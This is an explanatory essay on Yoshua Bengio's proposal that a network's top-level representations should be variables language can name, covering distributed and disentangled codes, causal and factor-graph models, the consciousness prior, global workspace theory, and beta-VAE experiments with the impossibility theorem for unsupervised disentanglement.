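# Learning high-level representations that language can name: Bengio's system-2 proposal and its tests

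## What it means for a representation to be local, distributed or disentangled

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Given a photograph, it turns the pixels into a list of numbers, one per unit, then turns that list into another, and so on through its layers. Each list is a representation of the photograph, and later lists tend to be more abstract. For example, a number near the end may track whether there is a dog in the picture, while the early numbers track only light and dark. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped found deep learning (the study of networks with many layers), has argued since 2017 that the most abstract representation should consist of variables that people have words for. Researchers have since tried to train networks to represent such variables, to build the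 variables in by design, and to find them in networks that weren't designed to have them.

Their results are hard to interpret without some idea of what it means for a variable to be "in" a network. We can see the difficulty in a very small example world.

### One world in three codes

Suppose the world contains only cubes and balls, each red or blue, so there are four possible objects. A whole-object code gives each object its own unit. A property code has two units, one that is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and one that is 1 for a cube and 0 for a ball. A rotated code treats those two numbers as a point on a plane and turns the axes by 45 degrees, so that its first unit holds (colour + shape)/√2 and the second (shape − colour)/√2.

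| Object | (a) Whole-object code | (b) Property code | (c) Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| red ball | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| blue cube | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| blue ball | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three codes carry the same information. No two objects share an entry in any column, so anyone with the table can translate one code into another. They differ in how much an observer learns from a single unit. If the first unit of the property code is on, the object is red. If the first unit of the rotated code reads 0.71, the object is either a red ball or a blue cube. That unit measures how many of the properties "red" and "cube" an object has, and English has no word for this.

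*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that the field still uses. In a local representation, one unit stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. The whole-object code is local. The property code is distributed over objects, since a red cube is a pattern over two units and the colour unit also helps represent red balls. Both units have clear names, so a distributed representation can be interpretable, although people often use "distributed" to mean "uninterpretable".

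Hinton (1989) complained in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that much confusion came from failing to see that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and some vocabulary. The property code is distributed relative to the words "red cube" and "blue ball" but local relative to "red" and "cube". One can always make a given network local by inventing a new vocabulary, for instance by coining a word for the odd quantity in the first unit of the rotated code. Course slides from the University of Toronto compare this kind of term to "moving", which also means little until someone adds "relative to what". Bengio's proposal fixes the vocabulary as the one people already speak.

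### Why networks use distributed codes

Using one unit per object is easy to understand but quickly becomes impractical. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) explain in the textbook *Deep Learning* that n units can distinguish 2ⁿ cases if each can be on or off independently, but only n cases if exactly one is on at a time. The cubes and balls, which have two such on-or-off properties, need two independent units, or four with one unit per object. Objects with twenty such properties need 20 independent units, or 1,048,576 with one unit per object.

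The argument goes back to the 1980s, when Hinton and colleagues made it in terms of information. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit. A unit that is on one time in a thousand, as it would be in a whole-object code for a thousand equally common objects, conveys about a hundredth of a bit. They also concluded that units with large, overlapping zones encode continuous quantities such as position more precisely than units with small, separate ones, provided that only a few things need locating at once. If each unit responds to anything within a zone of radius r and the zones overlap, the precision with which n units together locate a point in k dimensions grows as n·rᵏ⁻¹. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise. If each unit instead has its own small cell with no overlap, precision grows only as the kth root of n.

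However, 2ⁿ is an upper limit. Three units that each split a plane in two with a straight line can mark out at most seven regions, because one of the eight possible combinations of their outputs never occurs. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, in general, n such units on an input with d dimensions distinguish on the order of nᵈ regions, which is still far more than n.

The property code also helps learning, which arguably matters more than the count. When a network with this code learns that red cubes are heavy, training strengthens the connections from both the colour unit and the shape unit, so the network also raises its estimates of how heavy red balls and blue cubes are. If red balls then prove to be light, training weakens the connection from colour, and the network comes to associate heaviness with cubes. With the whole-object code, the network has to learn the weight of each object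 separately. Hinton and colleagues use a similar example about chimpanzees, gorillas and a taste for onions.

A code that gives each property its own unit doesn't record which properties belong to the same object. If a network has one unit each for red, blue, cube and ball, a red cube next to a blue ball turns on all four units. A red ball next to a blue cube turns on the same four, so the code can't distinguish the two scenes. This is called the binding problem. A related weakness is that a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold can't use the property code to pick out "red cubes and blue balls" as one class, though it can easily do so with the whole-object code. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss almost the same case, with red cars and green trucks, but aren't concerned by it because people rarely want such categories.

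### A unit, a direction, a slot or a sentence

The claim that a network represents a concept locally can mean at least four things, and different evidence would support each.

In the strictest case, a single unit stands for the concept, as the colour unit does in the property code. This case is also the most convenient, because a researcher could then list a network's concepts by listing its units, as Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* points out.

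A direction is a weighted combination of units. The rotated code has no unit for red, but adding (0.71, −0.71) to any blue object turns it red. The blue ball at (0, 0) becomes the red ball, and the blue cube at (0.71, 0.71) becomes the red cube at (1.41, 0). Networks trained on real images can also have such directions. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a model of faces in which taking the vector for a man with glasses, subtracting the vector for a man without glasses and adding the vector for a woman without glasses produces images of women with glasses. A nameable direction is weaker evidence than a nameable unit, because even two units, with only two axes, have infinitely many directions, and someone looking for one that fits a given word has many chances to find it.

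A slot is a group of units that a network sets aside for one object or one role. Hinton and colleagues proposed separate groups for the doer of an action and the thing acted upon, each able to hold a pattern for any item. In their words, "What is localized is the role." The group as a whole is local, while its contents are distributed. Two slots also solve the binding problem above, since one can hold the pattern for a red cube while the other holds the pattern for a blue ball. Showing that a network has one slot per object does not establish whether anyone could find "red" inside a slot.

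Finally, the element can be a sentence. A variable might be the statement "the cube is red", with the values true and false. The sentence serves as the variable's name. Bengio's 2026 Scientist AI design uses variables of this kind. The network that estimates the statement's probability can be as distributed as any other, so understanding the variable does not guarantee understanding the computation behind it.

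### Disentangled representations

Colour and shape are the toy world's factors of variation, the quantities that generate what an observer sees. A representation is disentangled if an observer can read each factor from its own separate part of the representation. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made this a goal for the field. They reasoned that nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will need, so a network should separate as many as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

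The property code is disentangled by any standard. The whole-object code is not disentangled, because its red-cube unit switches off both when the cube turns blue and when it turns into a ball. Whether the rotated code is disentangled is disputed. Most measures of disentanglement in use by 2018 required one unit per factor, and both units of the rotated code mix colour with shape. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) offered a definition under which it passes. The definition starts from transformations of the world, such as repainting an object or moving it, and requires the representation to split into subspaces, each of which changes under one kind of transformation but not under the others. The subspaces do not have to line up with units. In the rotated code, repainting moves the point along one diagonal and swapping shapes moves it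 along the other, so the code meets the definition. The whole-object code fails even this test, since the step from blue to red is different for cubes and balls.

The next layer of a network can undo the rotation with a different set of weights, but a person who wants to name the units would need to know the angle, which unlabelled data alone does not supply. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) discusses why no method can disentangle arbitrary data without either labels or built-in assumptions.

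A factor with its own name can't always be represented separately from related factors, either. Rotations about the x and y axes have different names, but a quarter turn about x followed by one about y leaves an object in a different orientation than the same turns in the opposite order. Higgins and colleagues conclude that a disentangled representation has to keep rotations about all three axes together in one part.

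### Causes and factors

Colour and shape have no influence on each other in the toy world, but most things that people name do influence one another. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, use the example of altitude and average temperature, where higher places are colder. A statistician can write the joint probability as P(altitude) × P(temperature given altitude) or as P(temperature) × P(altitude given temperature), and both fit the records equally well. Only the first, however, follows the direction of cause and effect, which matters when somebody changes one of the variables. Carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers the temperature around it, but heating a mountain village does not change its altitude.

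A structural causal model captures this asymmetry. It has one equation per variable, of the form Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Nᵢ), where the Nᵢ are noise terms independent of one another. With altitude in kilometres and temperature in degrees Celsius, the model might read:

altitude := N₁

temperature := 15 − 6.5 × altitude + N₂

An intervention sets a variable or alters its equation from outside, leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting altitude to 2 replaces the first line, and the second then gives 2 degrees plus noise. Setting temperature to 30 replaces the second line but doesn't affect altitude, because temperature does not appear in altitude's equation. A model with the arrow reversed could match every weather record and still wrongly predict that a heatwave lowers a village's altitude. Passive observation therefore usually narrows the possible causal structures only to a set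 that fit equally well, and a learner generally needs interventions to choose among them.

Interventions also distinguish the property code from the rotated one. Repainting a ball changes one number in the property code and two in the rotated code. Information that an intervention had changed only one property would give a learner a hint about which axes to prefer.

A factor graph shows how variables depend on each other but not which causes which. It represents their joint distribution as a product of factors and connects each factor to the variables that appear in it. Suppose the cubes and balls come in two boxes with different mixes of colours, and that shape affects whether an object rolls. Then P(box, colour, shape, rolls) = f₁(box, colour) × f₂(shape, rolls). A graph is sparse when each factor links only a few variables, which can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to describe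 the distribution. Twenty two-valued variables in a chain, with a factor for each neighbouring pair, need 19 tables of 4 numbers, or 76 in all, while a table of every combination has over a million entries.

Goyal and Bengio see the same sparsity in language. A sentence about dropping a ball mentions very few things and still predicts well where the ball will end up, while no comparable rule predicts one pixel of an image from three others. Sparsity depends on the choice of variables, and rotating the code reduces it. In the rotated version of the example, f₁ must compute the colour from both units and f₂ must compute the shape from both, so each factor links three variables instead of two.

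### System 1 and system 2

Bengio expects nameable variables at the level he calls system 2, a term from psychology. Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction between two styles of thought. System 1 is fast and effortless and does many things in parallel, like steering a car along a familiar road. System 2 is slow and goes one step at a time, as when roadworks force the driver to think. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton sort AI tasks the same way. Recognising an object belongs to system 1, and anything people solve by a deliberate sequence of conscious steps belongs to system 2. Goyal and Bengio also apply the terms to knowledge. System 2 knowledge is roughly what a person can put into words, and system 1 knowledge is the intuitive remainder, such as how to ride a bicycle. People can refer to this remainder in words but mostly can't spell it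 out, so someone can talk sensibly about cycling without knowing how they keep their balance. A network full of nameless units therefore doesn't contradict Bengio's proposal, as long as some level above them has variables with names.

Three questions apply to every attempt to find or build representations that language can name. Do nameable variables appear? Is each one local or distributed, and if it is local, is the element a unit, a direction, a slot or a sentence? Are the variables causally related, so that intervening on one changes the variables that depend on it and no others?

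## Bengio's proposal for representations that language can name

Before Bengio's proposal, researchers already hoped that a network's top level would hold the concepts people talk about. They built deep networks expecting each layer to form more abstract features from those below it. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) gives this as the central motivation for depth. It adds a less common motivation, which Bengio had put forward in 2009, that deep layers might help to separate the factors of variation. In *Learning High-Level Representations for Agents*, a talk at MIT, Bengio described the dream of the field as a hierarchy whose highest level captures abstract concepts that people can communicate with language, and said that reaching it was still a challenge.

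In their 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues listed ten general assumptions about the world that might help a network disentangle the factors behind its data. Several return in the later proposal. Only a small fraction of the possible factors should matter for any one input, only a few should change from one moment to the next, and good high-level factors should depend on each other in simple ways. The review also includes a short theory of why names exist. Data tend to fall into clusters, such as dogs and cats, with few cases in between, and people named the clusters that their brains had discovered and their culture had passed on. If that is right, a network that finds the same clusters should arrive at categories that already have names. But the review left open how to turn "disentangle the factors" into a quantity that training could maximise.

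Language could also help more directly. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) hypothesised that a brain learning alone tends to get stuck in mediocre solutions that small adjustments can't improve, especially when learning very abstract concepts. He suggested that what other people say gives the learner hints about which abstractions are worth having.

### The 2017 mechanism

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed one more assumption, that a good top level lets a learner pick out a few variables at a time and combine them into a statement that is true, or at least useful for deciding what to do. A prior is a learner's preference for some solutions over others before it sees any data, and Bengio meant to add this one to training as an extra term. He used "consciousness" to mean only what someone is attending to and can report, not subjective experience.

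Suppose a robot is watching a wobbly pile of blocks near the edge of a table, which is close to an example in the paper. At each moment t it receives an observation sₜ, such as a camera image. An encoder network F combines the observation with what came before:

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The result, hₜ, is the full state. It is a very long vector that summarises everything the robot currently represents about its surroundings, from the tilt of the pile to the colour of the wall. Bengio compares it to the content of almost the whole brain. An attention network C then selects a little of it:

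cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

This small attended state, cₜ, serves as a thought. It depends on the previous attended state, so one thought can lead to the next. It also depends on random noise zₜ, which varies what the robot attends to, letting it explore different interpretations and plans. In the example, cₜ might contain the pile, the edge of the table and the prediction that the pile will fall.

Bengio chose the blocks because their future is hard to predict in pixels but easy to predict in words. Nobody can say where each block will land, so a network that predicts future pixels must account for an enormous range of possible images. But people can judge well whether the pile will fall off the table, and that is the part that affects what to do next.

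A prediction needs checking later. A verifier network V compares the attended state from k steps ago with the full state now and outputs a single number:

V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ) ∈ ℝ

The number could be an estimate of the probability that the earlier statement is true, given what the robot now sees. If the blocks are on the floor, the number should be high for "the pile will fall". More generally, if some attended elements B are used to predict later elements A, training can maximise log P(A | B). The error signal passes back through the predictor into the encoder F and adjusts what hₜ contains, so training also pushes the encoder to form variables that allow good short statements. This is the main way the 2017 design is supposed to produce high-level variables.

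### Why prediction can't train the attention

The same objective gives bad results if it is also used to train attention. The highest possible value of log P(A | B) is 0, which a learner reaches by predicting something certain. Suppose the robot predicts with 90% confidence that the pile will fall, and it does. Its score is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If it predicts that the wall will still be white, it scores almost exactly 0. Attention trained on this score would select the wall's color and other facts that are trivially predictable but useless.

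Bengio saw this problem but did not solve it. He suggested that the attention might eventually learn from the reward an agent gets for acting well, perhaps with some short-term substitute, and that a term favouring diversity might keep it from staying on one topic. Diversity alone would not be enough, because a robot could spread its attention evenly over thousands of equally dull facts. Reward should do better, but it ties the choice of concepts to the agent's particular tasks. Bengio also allowed for other objectives alongside prediction, such as reconstructing the raw input, which would at least stop the encoder from making everything predictable by discarding most of the information.

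### Names for variables and sentences for thoughts

The verifier also needs a way to identify which variable a prediction is about. Suppose the robot predicts that the top block will end at height 0, and somebody catches it at height 1. If the attended state contains only the number 0, nothing indicates which of the many numbers in the new full state to compare it with. A search for the closest match would find some other object at height 0 and count the prediction as correct. Bengio proposes storing each value with a key that serves as the variable's name, here something like "height of the top block". The verifier can then match the keys and compare the values, and the robot learns from its mistake. In 2017 he left open whether a network should have explicit keys or learn something equivalent.

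The last equation connects the attended state to language. Another recurrent network, U, turns it into an utterance, taking into account what the agent has already said:

uₜ = U(cₜ, uₜ₋₁)

Bengio expected U to be fairly simple, since a sentence, like an attended state, involves only a few concepts. U would lose information because a mental image is richer than its description. Conversely, hearing a sentence can bring about an attended state. He argued that if training makes attended states match sentences that other people say, individual elements of hₜ become more likely to correspond to something that a word or phrase can express.

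That would be a mild kind of supervision. Bengio recommended starting with toy experiments that used no language, so that researchers could tell whether the objective alone had led to the right concepts. He pointed out that babies learn intuitive physics without language.

### The 2019 revision

Bengio posted a revised text of *The Consciousness Prior* in December 2019. The equations for F, C, V and U survive, with a memory added from which the verifier can retrieve old attended states. But the 2017 text never mentions factor graphs, and in the revision the prior *is* the assumption that high-level variables form a sparse one. In symbols,

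P(S) = (1/Z) ∏ⱼ fⱼ(Sⱼ)

where S is the set of all the variables, each factor fⱼ depends on a small subset Sⱼ, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Bengio adds that most factors should be strong. Take a factor that links "the cup was dropped" to "the cup is on the floor a second later". Suppose it equals 100 when the two statements are both true or both false, and 1 otherwise. With no other factors, a dropped cup is on the floor with probability 100/101, or 99%. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 100, the probability would be 52%, too close to chance to be worth stating. In his terms, each factor should create a "strong dip" in the energy, which is the negative logarithm of the unnormalised probability. Sentences worth saying tend to meet both conditions, since they involve few concepts and tell the listener a lot.

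The change affects what one could test. The 2017 text describes an architecture and a way to train it, so an experiment could fail because of the design of C or V. The revised prior is a claim about the world as people describe it, so its truth doesn't depend on which network one builds. Attention becomes part of the inference method, which visits the relevant pieces of the graph in turn. Bengio doubted that a learner should ever store the whole graph and suggested that it could create new factors as needed.

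### A bottleneck from neuroscience

The revision also relies much more on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly without awareness. A few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all these processes. A person is conscious of what is in the workspace and can usually report it.

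Goyal and Bengio use the theory for two purposes, one of which is to explain how separate modules could come to share a vocabulary. A warning of fire might come from smell or from sight, and the modules that receive it need to be able to use it in either case. If everything has to pass through one narrow channel, the modules are pushed toward compatible representations, and one module can then substitute for another.

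Goyal and Bengio also use the limits of working memory to argue for sparsity. They propose that a brain with billions of neurons thinks about only a few things at once because a few are usually enough. If each factor links only a few variables, an inference step only has to bring those few into agreement, much as a computer processor loads two or three numbers into its registers for each operation. By limiting working memory, evolution may even have forced people's high-level knowledge into a sparse form.

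A small workspace fits the theory but is weak evidence for the prior. It might have other explanations, such as the resources needed to broadcast to the whole brain, and a creature with a small workspace would have to describe the world in sparse terms whether or not they were accurate. Bengio partly accepts this. He describes the joint distribution as a very rough approximation that agents learn in order to plan, reason and imagine.

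### What Goyal and Bengio assume

At the NeurIPS conference in 2019, Bengio presented these ideas as a programme for the whole field. In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, he argued that tasks such as reasoning and planning would push networks to discover the concepts that people manipulate with language. Goyal and Bengio set out the programme at length in 2020 and revised it in 2022. They describe it as a set of inductive biases, which are a learner's built-in preferences for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Convolution, which applies the same detector at every place in an image, is a familiar example.

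They think the most important bias may be that high-level variables can generally be named. They reason that people find out what someone is conscious of mainly by asking, so the variables handled consciously must be close to the words used to report them. A network's top-level representations would only need a simple relationship to what people would say in the same situation, which a system could learn by hearing language while it acts in an environment. They don't want researchers to force human labels onto the network. They also suspect that the underlying abilities are older than language, since corvids can reason surprisingly well about new problems.

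These variables are also often causal. Words tend to refer to agents, objects that agents control, actions, and properties of all of these. In *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2021) diagrams the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" with four variables. The ball's later position depends on its earlier position, whether a hand is holding it, and the action of dropping. The action is an intervention that switches between two mechanisms, one in which the ball stays where it is and one in which it falls. The same diagram supports the counterfactual "if I had dropped the ball, it would have fallen". Goyal and Bengio want such mechanisms because they keep working when circumstances change. They contrast E = mc², which should hold in all circumstances, with a rule that a country's GDP grows by 5% a year, which may fit the records well but fail as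 soon as conditions change.

They also assume that when the world changes, few of the high-level variables or mechanisms are directly affected. An action happens at one place and time, so it can directly affect only a few things, and everything else follows from those. Locking one door in a labyrinth may change the best route entirely, but a single sentence can explain what happened. When no short explanation is available, people sometimes invent a word for a new variable that makes the change easy to explain. Bengio (2020), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, adds that if a change is local, a learner has few bits to update and so needs few observations. In the chain of twenty two-valued variables from the previous section, a change to one of the 19 tables leaves 72 of the 76 numbers as they were. A learner working with pixels would have much more to update, since switching off a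 lamp alters nearly all of them.

The next assumption is that the factor graph is sparse, and the case for it rests on the contrast between the dropped ball and the pixel that nobody can predict from three others. But "If I drop the ball, it will fall" is short partly because the speaker omits what the listener can take for granted, such as that no string is attached and that they aren't in orbit. A factor that included all those conditions would link many more variables. Goyal and Bengio could answer that factors are only probabilistic and that rare exceptions reduce accuracy only slightly. They also limit the claim to knowledge that people can conveniently put into words. That makes the claim safer, but it comes close to saying that what fits into short sentences involves few concepts. The more substantial claim is that such knowledge covers enough of the world to justify a special subsystem,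 which can't be established from sentences alone.

Finally, rules apply to many instances. "If John is hungry, he looks for food" is a special case of a rule about any hungry human, and a learner should store the general rule once and apply it to John. In his lecture, Bengio replaces the ball with a phone and then with a "ZOG". Someone who has never heard of a zog will still expect it to fall if it is something one can hold and drop. Goyal and Bengio hope networks can generalise in this way to combinations that never occurred in training, which they thought the networks of the time did poorly. Storing general rules also means the learner does not need a huge graph with a separate factor for every object in the world.

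### Why tables and chairs shouldn't be independent

Many disentangling methods assumed that high-level variables are statistically independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. Bengio and his co-authors made a similar claim in 2012, when they wrote that different factors tend to change independently. He rejected the independence assumption in the 2019 revision, using the example of a fork and a knife, and Goyal and Bengio make the same argument with tables and chairs.

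For example, suppose 30% of rooms contain a table, 40% contain a chair, and 90% of the rooms with a table also have a chair. Then 27% of rooms contain both. If "table" and "chair" were independent, the figure would be 12%. A model whose top-level variables have to be independent can either get the 27% wrong or use variables other than "table" and "chair".

The second option is always mathematically possible, but Goyal and Bengio point out that it makes the rules relating the variables less sparse and harder to state. In the model where temperature equals 15 − 6.5 × altitude + N₂, altitude and temperature depend on each other, but altitude and the noise term N₂ are independent and together carry the same information. N₂ measures how much warmer a place is than its altitude would suggest. People can just about express that in a phrase, but their rules mostly use temperature. "Water freezes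 below zero" links two variables, temperature and the state of the water. Rewritten in terms of N₂, the rule has to link three, because working out the temperature also requires the altitude.

Goyal and Bengio cite one piece of evidence from trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers that are independent by construction. Those numbers usually don't represent anything a word could name, but work on GAN dissection found that many units a few layers later do. Goyal and Bengio's argument implies this result, although units nearer the image may be easier to name for other reasons, such as being closer to visible objects.

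In the MIT talk, Bengio suggested that high-level variables are still independent in another sense, because someone can modify one without directly modifying the others. For example, the positions of a hand and the ball it is holding are almost perfectly correlated, but if the hand opens, the two can move separately.

### Why factor graphs and not directed graphs

Goyal and Bengio object to representing nameable variables with a directed graph, even if the variables are causal. In such a graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and all the knowledge about a variable sits in one conditional distribution, its probability given its direct causes. They argue that people's knowledge comes as separate rules, many of which can bear on the same variable. For example, wet grass may be due to rain, a sprinkler or dew, and a person can learn about each without revising what they know about the others.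 A directed model puts all three into one table with eight rows, one for each combination of causes, and a fourth cause doubles it to sixteen. In a factor graph, one adds another factor that links the new cause to the grass. Simple pairwise factors can't express every way in which causes might combine, so some rules would need larger ones. The directed model's difficulty gets worse with general rules, since one rule may apply to thousands of objects and each object may fall under many rules.

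Their other objection concerns equilibrium. People say that the voltage across a wire determines the current and also that the current determines the voltage. The usual directed graphs don't allow cycles, so they can't represent both statements at once.

An ordinary factor graph doesn't distinguish causes from effects, so it can't by itself predict what an intervention will do. Goyal and Bengio therefore want to mark each variable in a causal factor as a cause or an effect, which gives each rule its own causal direction. When they explain interventions in detail, they still use structural causal models.

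### How local the variables are meant to be

Bengio's 2017 paper is compatible with both local units and local directions. A few passages could easily lead readers to think the proposal means one unit per word. For example, he writes that attention picks out a few "axes or dimensions" of the representation, and that individual dimensions should tend to match a word or phrase. Elsewhere he writes of "elements or projections", and he requires only that some simple transformation of hₜ can extract each factor. The rotated code from the toy world meets that requirement, although neither of its units has a name.

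In the 2019 revision hₜ becomes something like a set of elements, each of which is one variable. An element has a key and a value, and in a neural network both are usually vectors, so it is closest to a slot. Goyal and Bengio explain how such elements work using the attention formula found in transformers, the networks behind current language models:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here V is a table of values, not the verifier. A computation that needs an input sends out a query, one row of Q. The formula scores each element by how well its key, a row of d numbers in K, matches the query. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and returns the weighted average of the values. For example, two elements with scaled scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 10 and 0, the result is 8.8. Goyal and Bengio think conscious attention is closer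 to a hard choice, which would return 10, but soft blending makes training easier.

They interpret the key as both a name and a type. A rule about dropping can query for "something one can hold", and any element whose key is close enough to the query can fill the role. They call this a "distributed type" because what counts as holdable is a region in a space of vectors, so no single unit has to represent it. Layers in earlier networks without attention always read from the same units, so they can't swap one object for another in this way.

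Goyal and Bengio say that the map from high-level representations to language is simple but lossy. Putting a representation into words often loses uncertainty and gradual differences in a property, and a concept that has a single word in one language may need a phrase in another. They describe words as "mostly pointers to knowledge which belongs to system 1". For example, the word "cycling" can point to a person's knowledge of how to keep their balance, even if they can't explain it.

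Bengio regards this reliance on intuitive knowledge as an advantage over the symbolic AI of earlier decades, in which programs manipulated hand-written facts and rules. In the 2021 lecture he says that to avoid the pitfalls of that approach, a new system needs, among other things, distributed representations, learning from large amounts of data and a way to handle uncertainty. In the revision of *The Consciousness Prior* he warns against simply putting symbolic logic on top of a neural network, because the logic would lose the generalisation that distributed representations provide.

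This latitude makes the proposal hard to refute, and one counterexample proves little. A variable without a name might be part of what the lossy map leaves out, or people might not have coined a word for it yet. Having a name doesn't show that a variable is high-level either, because, as Goyal and Bengio note, people can also talk about a single pixel or an L-shaped edge. A useful test has to measure how often nameable variables appear and how closely they match their names, and then check whether training with the proposed assumptions improves the result.

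### What the papers left untested

Neither version of *The Consciousness Prior* reports an experiment. Goyal and Bengio review many experiments by their own group and others, but they write that combining the assumptions in a single system is still mostly an open problem. They say researchers had made much progress on representing objects and much less on the rest. Bengio's 2021 lecture ends with a list of unsolved problems, including how to learn the encoder, the mechanisms and the graph together, and how to learn what to attend to, a problem he had left open four years earlier.

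Researchers have built some of the parts. Bengio and colleagues used the speed at which a model adapts to a change to infer which of two variables causes the other, and Goyal and others built networks of modules that communicate through attention. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent with a small attended state much like cₜ. The agent represents its situation as a set of objects. Given a candidate action, it selects a small set of fixed size using "semi-hard" attention, which keeps the best matches and discards the others completely. It then predicts how this small set will change and uses the result to update the full one. Planning therefore goes through a bottleneck, but the selection rule does not encourage the selected elements to correspond to words.

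The sparsity of the factor graph got even less attention. These papers support it mainly with example sentences and the analogy with knowledge graphs. None of them measures how many variables from a large nameable set it takes to predict another one well.

The workspace idea has since received support from research on language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, identifies directions inside the company's models that dispose a model to say particular words. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, and the models use them much more for deliberate reasoning than for routine tasks. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists whose work Bengio had relied on, were impressed. They and their colleagues wrote in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations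 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that this division appeared with training even though neither the architecture nor the training explicitly called for it. They also stressed a difference from their own theory, which predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the nameable directions in the language model run through the same units that carry everything else.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, examined how a concept gets into this nameable form. The experiments gave open-weight language models the same passage with different tasks, only some of which required knowing the passage's language. In the main model, a single linear readout could identify the language whatever the task was, with 57.5% accuracy when the task didn't require it and 80.8% when the task asked for it directly, compared with 9% for a readout fitted to shuffled labels. The nameable form was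 clearly stronger when the task needed it. Attention produced this form by carrying the information to the position where the model was about to answer, mostly within a band of middle layers. Mazaheri found no gate there that admits information already present, though a gate might still control the gathering itself. These results support Bengio's choice of attention as the mechanism, but not the idea of a threshold that Goyal and Bengio took from workspace theory.

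They also count against one of Goyal and Bengio's main claims, that more data and computing power would be insufficient without additional inductive biases. Nameable directions formed in transformers that already had soft attention but had not been given a sparse factor graph, a verifier or a separate attended state. But these networks learn by predicting human text, and a representation for each word is plainly useful for that task. Bengio had asked in 2017 whether a learner with no access to language would arrive at the same concepts, and experiments on language models can't answer that question.

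## The 12,000-model test of learning factors without labels

Image networks trained without labels offer a fairer test of that question because they never see words. In the late 2010s, most research of this kind assumed that the factors of variation behind an image are statistically independent, an assumption Bengio later rejected. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) tried to discover these factors from raw pixels, which they saw as a step towards AI that learns and reasons as people do.

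### Pressure towards independent units

Their method modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image x into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The encoder doesn't output exact numbers. For each unit it gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Training a β-VAE maximises the average over all images of

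E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction, and is high when the decoder, given the draw z, assigns a high probability to the original image. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed target in which each unit independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z). For one unit with mean μ and spread σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The number β sets the weight of this penalty, and β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

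A unit with mean 0 and spread 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it also gives the decoder no information. To convey where an object is, the encoder has to vary the mean or narrow the spread, and both incur a penalty. A mean of 2 with a spread of 0.1 incurs about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which β = 4 multiplies to about 15. The encoder therefore learns to pass on only information that improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, and a high β often makes the rebuilt images worse.

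*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) tries to explain why a β-VAE would give each factor its own unit. They trained networks on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1 the network spread the two coordinates over four units, and with β = 150 it used two. They reasoned that when units are noisy, similar images should have similar codes, so that confusing them does little harm. But a rotated code, in which each unit mixes several factors, would keep similar images just as close together. To explain why units line up with single factors, they suggested that some factors matter more for reconstruction than others. An error of a few pixels in position ruins the match, so position needs more precision than size. The encoder sets the precision of each unit separately, so it can encode position more precisely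 than size only if they have separate units.

Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors and limited its capacity. Below 5 nats, all the capacity went to position. Size began to receive capacity at about 6 nats, followed by shape and rotation. Horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares, so the capacity limit doesn't explain why a network would represent position along those two axes rather than a pair of diagonals.

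### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence can't determine the factors. Suppose that images depend on an object's size s and hue h, and that these are independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (s + h)/√2 and u₂ = (h − s)/√2

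The mixtures u₁ and u₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder can recover the size as (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and the hue as (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and draw the same object as before. It produces the same images equally often, so we cannot tell from any number of unlabelled images whether the real factors are size and hue or the two mixtures.

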